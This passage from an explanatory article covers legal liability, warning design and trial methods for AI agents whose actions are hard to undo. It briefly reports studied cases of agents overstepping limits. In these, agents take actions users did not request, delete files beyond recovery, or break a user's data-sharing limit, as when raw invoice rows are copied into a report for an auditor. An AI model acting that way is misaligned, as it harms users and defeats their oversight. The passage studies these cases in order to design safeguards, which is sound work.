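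These articles won't help the manager soon, and perhaps not at all. They apply only to high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that these include specified uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not every use in those areas. An agent that ranks job applicants may be covered, but one that tidies folders probably isn't. Article 9 also concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and losing an archive may not pose such a risk.

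The EU has postponed these duties too. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 for the specified uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The new Product Liability Directive matters sooner for people who use agents at home. Its full text, available on the legal database Lexaris, defines software as a product. People who suffer harm have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

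As first published, the directive applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive covered those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product released on December 9 itself. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December", which brings products released on December 9 under the new rules. Agents placed on the market before then stay under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies them, which it can do through a software update. It is unclear whether a new default such as Auto mode would count as a substantial modification.

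The directive is blunter about warnings than the American rule. Recital 31, part of its explanatory introduction, says that a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe (Council of the European Union, 2024). A company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make because they aren't concentrating. Mistakenly approving a deletion after forty routine prompts seems a good example.

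Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. So the company couldn't defend itself simply by arguing that nobody can predict what an agent will do. It also couldn't rely on terms that make users responsible for the agent's actions, because Article 15 bars contracts from limiting this liability towards the injured person.

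Warnings still matter in two ways. The way a company presents a product, including its instructions, affects how much safety people can expect from it, and a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault. If the agent displayed "Rewind can't restore these files" beside a button for copying the folder, and the user ignored the warning, the company would have a better argument than if the warning had been on a help page.

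The directive covers only some of the losses that agents cause. It compensates people for destroyed or corrupted data unless the data is used for professional purposes, so it protects data like Davidov's family photos but not the manager's project folder. Much of the loss from deleted photos is sentimental, and each country's law determines how far people can claim for that. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) already found differences between the countries' draft laws on this point.

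Under the directive, money lost in a bad purchase doesn't count as damage on its own, and neither does losing a client over an email. Of the three hard-to-undo actions that Anthropic names for Cowork, the directive would therefore help mainly with deletions, and mainly at home. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving an AI agent's losses with the client.

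Other national laws may cover these gaps, but the EU has no common rule for them. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that Parliament is divided, with one Green member arguing that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house.

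### Purchases, refunds and the chance to correct a mistake

For purchases, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an older law that most American states have adopted, makes it risky for companies to offer no way of correcting a mistake. Section 10, as enacted in Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers people who make an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent" (an automated system, such as an online shop's ordering software). They can get out of the transaction if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, they report it promptly, and they meet some further conditions.

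An official comment reproduced in *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110* says this gives businesses an incentive to add safeguards, such as a confirmation screen. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) recommends such safeguards for AI agents that make purchases. A customer who could have corrected a mistake and didn't has arguably accepted the purchase.

It's less clear that section 10 protects someone whose own agent makes the mistake. If the manager types "10 chairs" instead of "1" into a shop's ordering system, the section's wording covers the error. If the manager asks for one chair and their agent orders ten, the manager made no error, and the shop's system may have worked correctly. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that AI agents can probably bind their users to contracts, even when no person reviews the deal, but treats section 10 as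 a significant exception. A shop could reasonably dispute that reading of section 10.

A confirmation screen may also improve a company's legal position without reducing the number of unwanted purchases. The test in Section 10 is whether the person had an opportunity to correct the error, and someone who clicks through the screen without reading it has had one.

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) on March 9 for businesses that use agents to handle queries, process refunds or recommend products. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The CMA wants businesses to be open with customers about using agents, but doing so doesn't shift the responsibility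 to the customer.

So if the manager's firm uses an agent that wrongly refuses a refund, the firm can't blame the software when the customer complains. The guidance isn't legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it indicates what the regulator will expect when it enforces the law. It covers what businesses owe their customers and doesn't settle what the agent's maker owes the firm.

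### Who should take the blame?

Critics of disclosure argue that it moves responsibility to people who can't check the agent. Paid testers approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands, so even if the manager approved a command, that is weak evidence that anyone understood the risk. The company also knows far more than users do about how the agent fails, and it can fix a problem for everyone at once. If a million users each spend five minutes making a backup because the product doesn't make one, they spend about 83,000 hours, or some 40 years of full-time work, on every job.

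The critics also worry that disclosure makes the company itself less careful. They can cite *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In its experiment, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were higher, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers compared what happened when this conflict of interest was disclosed and when it wasn't.

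Advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned, and that they exaggerated further because they expected the listener to discount their advice. Listeners did not discount it enough. As an invented example, suppose a jar holds $15 and an adviser with an undisclosed conflict suggests $18. After disclosure, the adviser suggests $22 and the listener subtracts $2. The listener's estimate of $20 is $5 too high, while believing the original $18 suggestion would have left it $3 too high.

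Later research suggests the result is less universal. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experimental results conflict, and that feedback, sanctions and social norms may reduce the harm. But they doubt the experiments with more favourable results, because those made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying.

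An agent company differs from the advisers in two ways. It discloses a fault in its product rather than a motive, and its managers have months to reconsider leaving the fault unfixed, while exaggerating a number takes a moment. The equivalent danger would be a company that documents the gap in its rewind feature and then gives the repair a lower priority. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. Anthropic strengthened its automatic check after publishing the 17% miss rate, which is one example against the worry, but it might have done so anyway. A better test would compare how long companies take to fix gaps they have told users about and gaps they haven't.

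Defenders of disclosure argue that some risk will remain whatever the company does, since an agent that can send email can send the wrong email. Users also decide which folders and accounts the agent can access, and only the manager using it, for example, knows that a client archive is irreplaceable. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) argues more generally that personal autonomy and consumer choice can sometimes outweigh safety, since people may want a cheaper but less safe product. A programmer with good backups might sensibly prefer a fast agent to one that stops before every deletion. But the programmer can make that choice only if they know about the risk, so the argument from autonomy depends on disclosure.

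Without a notice, the manager would also be worse off, because they would have the same product and no reason to copy the folder first. The legal rules allow both fixing a hazard and disclosing it, and the engineering standards require information about whatever risk remains after the other steps.

The two sides disagree less about particular cases than about disclosure in general. It seems fair to expect the manager to keep the archive out of the folder after a clear warning, because that takes a few seconds and the company can't know which files matter. It seems unfair to expect the manager to work out whether a terminal command bypasses the trash when the company could make every deletion recoverable. A warning about that hazard is useful while the company works on a repair, but it shouldn't make the manager responsible for the loss.

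## How should a disclosure be written, placed and tested?

A company that has made most deletions recoverable still needs to warn users about actions its agent can't undo, such as sending an email. Research on other products offers reasonable guidance on how to word these warnings. There is less evidence on when to show them to someone using an agent, and no published trial seems to have tested whether a better notice changes what people delegate.

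### What to put in the notice

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) recommends four parts for a warning: a signal word such as "Caution", the hazard, its consequences, and how to avoid them. Each part should be specific. In the experiments reviewed, people who read explicit warnings understood the hazard better and were more inclined to be careful. To keep the notice short, designers can drop any part that the others make obvious.

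An agent notice should therefore name the action, what the user could lose and what to do first. It should also include what the user could recover and until when, because many actions can be undone only for a limited time. This second recommendation is a judgement, as nobody seems to have compared agent notices with and without a recovery deadline.

*Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings*, by Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, recommends that a warning be Necessary, Explained, Actionable and Tested. A Microsoft team cut its guidance to these four words after finding that the company's engineers had no time to read the original 24 pages, which contained 68 pieces of advice. A warning is actionable if the user can realistically work out the right answer, whether or not anything is wrong. "The agent may make mistakes" fails this requirement. The team also advises asking users for whatever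 only they know. For example, an agent can count the files in the client archive, but only the project manager may know whether another copy exists. Reeder and colleagues report that engineers tended to remember the acronym, but they don't report whether users made better decisions as a result.

Amazon Web Services publishes similar advice for AI products in Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025). Designers should make clear before an action whether it is permanent, name what it will affect, and label the button "Delete" if it deletes something. The guide's own examples show how easily this slips. The sample message for adding labels to a server mentions that the user can easily reverse the change. The one for deleting a storage container explains that the agent will empty it first, but doesn't mention that this is permanent. (A further confirmation might follow.)

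The best evidence on what a disclosure should say comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers were asked to approve or reject an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set. In one case, the user allows the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request alone that it breaks the limit.

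| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with one sentence on the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

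Volunteers read in the consequence sentence that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. They had to decide for themselves whether that was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The sentence may have helped further, but each version had only 20 volunteers, and after statistical adjustment the difference from the log could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The sentence didn't help where the problem depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such harmful requests in each version. Half the requests in the study were harmful, whereas real users would see a far smaller share and would probably read less carefully.

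### Describing what undo leaves behind

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, advise companies to describe undo by its consequences, not just by the command it reverses. Restoring a file on the user's computer doesn't withdraw a version that the company has already released. In the manager's folder, "Restore the old index" describes only the command. A description of the consequences would add that colleagues will lose anything they have since written in the index and that the client will still have the email.

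The paper also recommends admitting when recovery is impossible and requiring a stricter check before such an action. It argues for both recommendations but doesn't test them on users. It reviewed 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers, and found that 40 clearly described the agent's tools but only two clearly described recovery. One person did most of the coding, and the documents weren't a representative sample, but the gap is large.

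TaskVM, a prototype by Yang and colleagues, implements something close to this advice in its interface. It marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it previews which completed steps it would restore and flags the effects it can't fix automatically. If the manager rolled back the tidying job, the preview would show that the files would return to their old folders but the email would remain sent.

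In a study of TaskVM, 37 people each used TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise the same pre-recorded agent runs. With TaskVM, they felt more able to recover from errors (5.56 out of 7, compared with 4.63) and trusted the system more (5.54, compared with 4.36). Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times with the chat interface.

TaskVM also let people edit the task's goals and see the state of each application, so these results don't show that the flags worked. The rise in trust, of more than a point, could be a problem because the agent behaved identically in both conditions and participants' own corrections succeeded equally often (18 of 35 by the end of the task). The study didn't measure whether people would then delegate more.

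A preview can also be wrong. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials. If a company can't guarantee that a rollback will work, it shouldn't list the step as simply "restorable", and it should check the result afterwards.

### When to interrupt, and how often

A user can act on different information at different times. When granting access, the manager can exclude the archive or copy it first. When approving a plan, they can choose to handle the email themselves, and just before the email goes out, they can open the attachment. It seems sensible for each notice to cover what the user can still change, though this is a judgement too.

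Checking only at the end isn't enough for irreversible actions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically ran from start to finish and left users to inspect the result, which is too late if the agent has already emailed a client, for example. Constant permission requests are the other extreme, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, criticises commercial agents for tending to offer automatic AI checks as the only alternative.

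In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether it helps to have users set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve every action, another was asked about only those that an AI check passed on to them, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things.

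The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who had to approve each action and 54% for those with the AI check. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision. When the agent then asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 17 of the 29 who saw the request approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that had to approve each action.

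Yan first assigned people at random but later put new recruits only into the rules group, so the late recruits could account for part of the difference between groups. The result is still a reason to offer users a concrete limit when they grant access, such as leaving out the archive, instead of a general promise to ask later.

A plan can't show the user the text of an email the agent hasn't written yet. Pochampally and colleagues point out that previewing every step may be infeasible when later steps depend on earlier results. They suggest showing the preview after the agent has prepared an action but before it carries it out.

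*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners cared whether they could undo an action, and it recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting people. No study gives a safe number of interruptions. Volunteers took 33 seconds with the consequence sentence. At that rate, five warnings a day would take the manager about three minutes and forty would take 22, and few people would keep reading forty.

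A company can reduce the number of prompts without hiding anything. If deleted files go to a holding folder, the agent doesn't need to stop before each deletion. If the agent has eight client emails to send, it can show them together. The company can then keep a visibly different warning for cases such as a new recipient outside the company or a file with no other copy. Research on habituation supports keeping warnings rare and making them look different from routine prompts, but the choice of cases is a judgement.

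### One vague notice, rewritten three times

Suppose the manager's product shows this notice on its start-up screen: "The agent may make mistakes. Check its work." The folder is on Google Drive, and the agent can run terminal commands. All names and file counts below are invented.

When the manager connects the folder, the new notice would read:

> The agent can change or delete anything in "Northgate project", including the client archive. Some deleted files may skip the trash, and rewind can't restore them. Our automatic check missed about 9 of 52 harmful actions in one test. Do you have another copy of the archive?
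>
> Buttons: "Copy the folder first", "Leave out the archive", "Continue without a copy"

"Mistakes" could mean anything from a typing error to an empty folder, so the notice specifies deletion and lists the files at risk. It leaves out terminal commands because the manager doesn't choose how the agent deletes files and may not know what a terminal is. The manager does need to know that deleted files may not be in the trash.

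The sentence gives a count instead of saying "may" because the manager is deciding how much protection to arrange. The range and the details of the test can go on the help page. But the manager also learns from the sentence that a check exists, which could make them bolder, so the company should test the notice with and without that sentence.

Only the manager can answer the question about another copy. A button for copying the folder replaces "Check its work", because people heed warnings more often when the precaution is easy. That finding comes from physical hazards such as a broken door, so applying it to warnings about AI agents is an extrapolation.

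When the agent presents its plan, the manager would see:

> 1. Move 180 files into five folders. You can move them back using a saved list.
> 2. Delete 34 duplicates. You can restore them until January 4, unless someone empties the trash first.
> 3. Rewrite the index. If you restore the old one later, colleagues will lose anything they have added since.
> 4. Email the summary to the team and to Dana Reyes at Northgate. You can't take this back.
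>
> Buttons: "Do steps 1 to 3 and draft the email", "Do all four steps", "Change the plan"

Each step now has its own statement instead of sharing a general warning, so the manager can see that only the email is permanent. Wogalter and colleagues report that people search lists faster than paragraphs and comply with them more. Step 2 gives a date so that the manager doesn't have to work out when the 30 days end. Step 3 follows Shi and DiFranzo's advice, because saying only "You can restore the index" would be true but would hide the damage to colleagues' work.

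The button for drafting the email comes first because drafting preserves most of the time savings and leaves the permanent step to the manager. This order is a judgement call, and some users will find it annoying.

The product can make the promise in step 2 only if it forces the agent to delete through the trash. Before the agent uses a terminal command instead, or emails someone else, it has to give the manager a new plan, because the description the manager approved would no longer match the job.

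Just before the email goes out, the notice would read:

> Send this email to Dana Reyes, who is outside your company? The agent used the salary spreadsheet to make the attachment. You can cancel for 30 seconds after sending. After that, you can't take it back.
>
> Buttons: "Open attachment", "Save as draft", "Send to client"

The revised "Check its work" warning identifies one attachment and gives the manager a reason to open it. Its sentence about salaries follows the consequence statement that Hossain and colleagues tested. That sentence is worded cautiously because their system records every file used to make a new one, but not which contents the agent copied. "The attachment contains salaries" might therefore be false, and a few false alarms would lead the manager to ignore the warning.

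The 30 seconds are more useful here than in an unattended job because the manager has just clicked the button and is still at the screen. The product would have to hold the message for that long itself. The button is labeled "Send to client" instead of "Yes", so someone who reads only the buttons still learns where the email is going.

If the agent hadn't used the salary spreadsheet, the disclosure would not need the sentence about it, and the rest would apply to every client email. The company could then show the recipient and attachment in an ordinary preview. When the agent has used the spreadsheet, the company could require the manager to type the client's name.

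### Practising on files that don't matter

Many users won't need to restore a file until they have lost something important. Li and colleagues propose a "security flight simulator", in which people face a simulated attack and learn from failing to notice it. A company could adapt the idea to teach the limits of undo by giving new users a folder of dummy files. The agent would delete some of them without moving them to the trash and email an invented client. The user would then press rewind and see what came back.

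This might help people remember limits that they would otherwise read about and then forget because they never encounter them, as drivers did with cruise control. For example, a user who has searched an empty trash folder has experienced the limit once.

There is little evidence for the simulator. In the groups that saw a reminder or an alert, over 90% of the people who noticed something wrong said they would be more cautious in future. That figure covers at most a few dozen people in each group and excludes everyone who noticed nothing. They answered right after the session, with no follow-up, and the simulated problem was deception by the agent. Practice could also make people overconfident, particularly if the exercise is easy and the rewind restores nearly everything.

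### The missing trial

A trial of these notices should randomly assign people to four groups, all with the same agent and safeguards. One group would get no disclosure, one a standing notice on the start-up screen, one a notice in each plan, and one a warning just before each irreversible step. The trial should run for at least four weeks, with several jobs a week, so that habituation has time to develop.

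The main outcome would be risky delegation, which means handing over an irreversible step without first making a copy or checking the result. Opening the attachment should count as checking, but clicking "Send" on a warning shouldn't. The researchers would also record which folders and accounts people connect, whether they back up before the agent starts, and how these choices change from the first week to the last.

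Tests of a notice also need to measure how often people delegate harmless jobs, in case the notice puts them off delegating anything. One way is to give every participant pairs of similar jobs, such as tidying a folder that keeps old versions of every file and tidying one that doesn't. A good notice should reduce delegation, or increase backups, mainly for the folder without old versions.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) shows why how often people delegate is a poor measure of a disclosure's effect. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of several AI systems, some of them poor, and they earned coins for doing well. Those who got partial information about the systems delegated about as often as those who got none, but they earned more coins except where poor systems were most common. The information presumably helped them choose when to delegate or which system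 to use, which a count of delegations alone would not show.

The four groups should get the same facts wherever possible. If only the final warning mentions the 30-day limit, the trial can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of information. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the same facts in the log and in the version with the consequence sentence. A fifth group could get a pause without a warning, to show how much of any effect comes from the interruption alone.

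A warning shown just before the email is sent comes after the user has granted access, so it can't change which folders they connect for that job, though it might change what they connect next time. The researchers should therefore compare everyone assigned to each group over the whole month, including people who never saw a warning. Comparing only those who saw one would be misleading, because users who handle the email themselves never reach the final warning. Yan's study had a similar problem, because people in the rules group saw an approval request only if their own rules called for one.

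Test participants also need something to lose. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical situations and acknowledges that their preferences may change once they experience real errors and benefits. Researchers can't ethically leave people's only family photos exposed without a warning, but they could supply the files and pay a bonus that depends on time saved and on which files are intact at the end. A company could then run a trial in its own product, where the comparison group keeps the existing notice.

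### Why the trial would count choices and not losses

The usual formula for the number of people per group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a notice with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size.

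If 40% of people delegate riskily without a notice and 30% with one, the top of the fraction is about 3.56 and the bottom is 0.1², or 0.01, which gives 356 people per group. Losses are much rarer, so a test that measures them needs far larger groups.

| Effect to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|
| Risky delegation falls from 40% to 30% | 356 people |
| The same fall, allowing for three comparisons with the no-disclosure group | 475 people |
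| One notice gives 30% risky delegation and another gives 25% | 1,251 people |
| Losses fall from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 2,000 | About 47,000 sessions |
| Losses fall by a quarter, from 1 in 1,000 sessions | About 220,000 sessions |

Both rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for ordinary office users. If a quarter of participants dropped out during the month, a trial with three comparisons would need to recruit about 634 people per group, or some 2,500 in all. That is large for a study of agent users but feasible. Testing which of two good notices is better would take many more participants.

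Detecting a halving of losses would require 47,000 sessions per group, because even that many would produce only about 47 losses without the notice and 23 or 24 with it. The requirement is probably higher because sessions from the same user aren't independent. Someone with no backups, for example, can lose files more than once. If each user contributed 20 sessions and their outcomes were only slightly correlated (0.05), each group would need about 92,000 sessions from 4,600 users.

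Most researchers will therefore measure behaviour, and a good result would not prove that the notice reduces harm. A one-quarter fall in risky delegation, from 40% to 30%, would cut losses by a quarter only if the people who changed their behaviour had been as likely to lose something as those who didn't. They might be careful users who already had backups, in which case the notice would prevent few losses. People who make a copy might also keep it where the agent can delete it, or feel safe enough to give the agent access to more folders.

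An agent company with enough users could run the larger trial, but it would have to count users' losses as well as sessions. Its records can show that the agent deleted a folder, but not whether anyone wanted to keep it. The company would need to ask users weeks later whether anything was missing, and some wouldn't know until they next looked for a deleted file.
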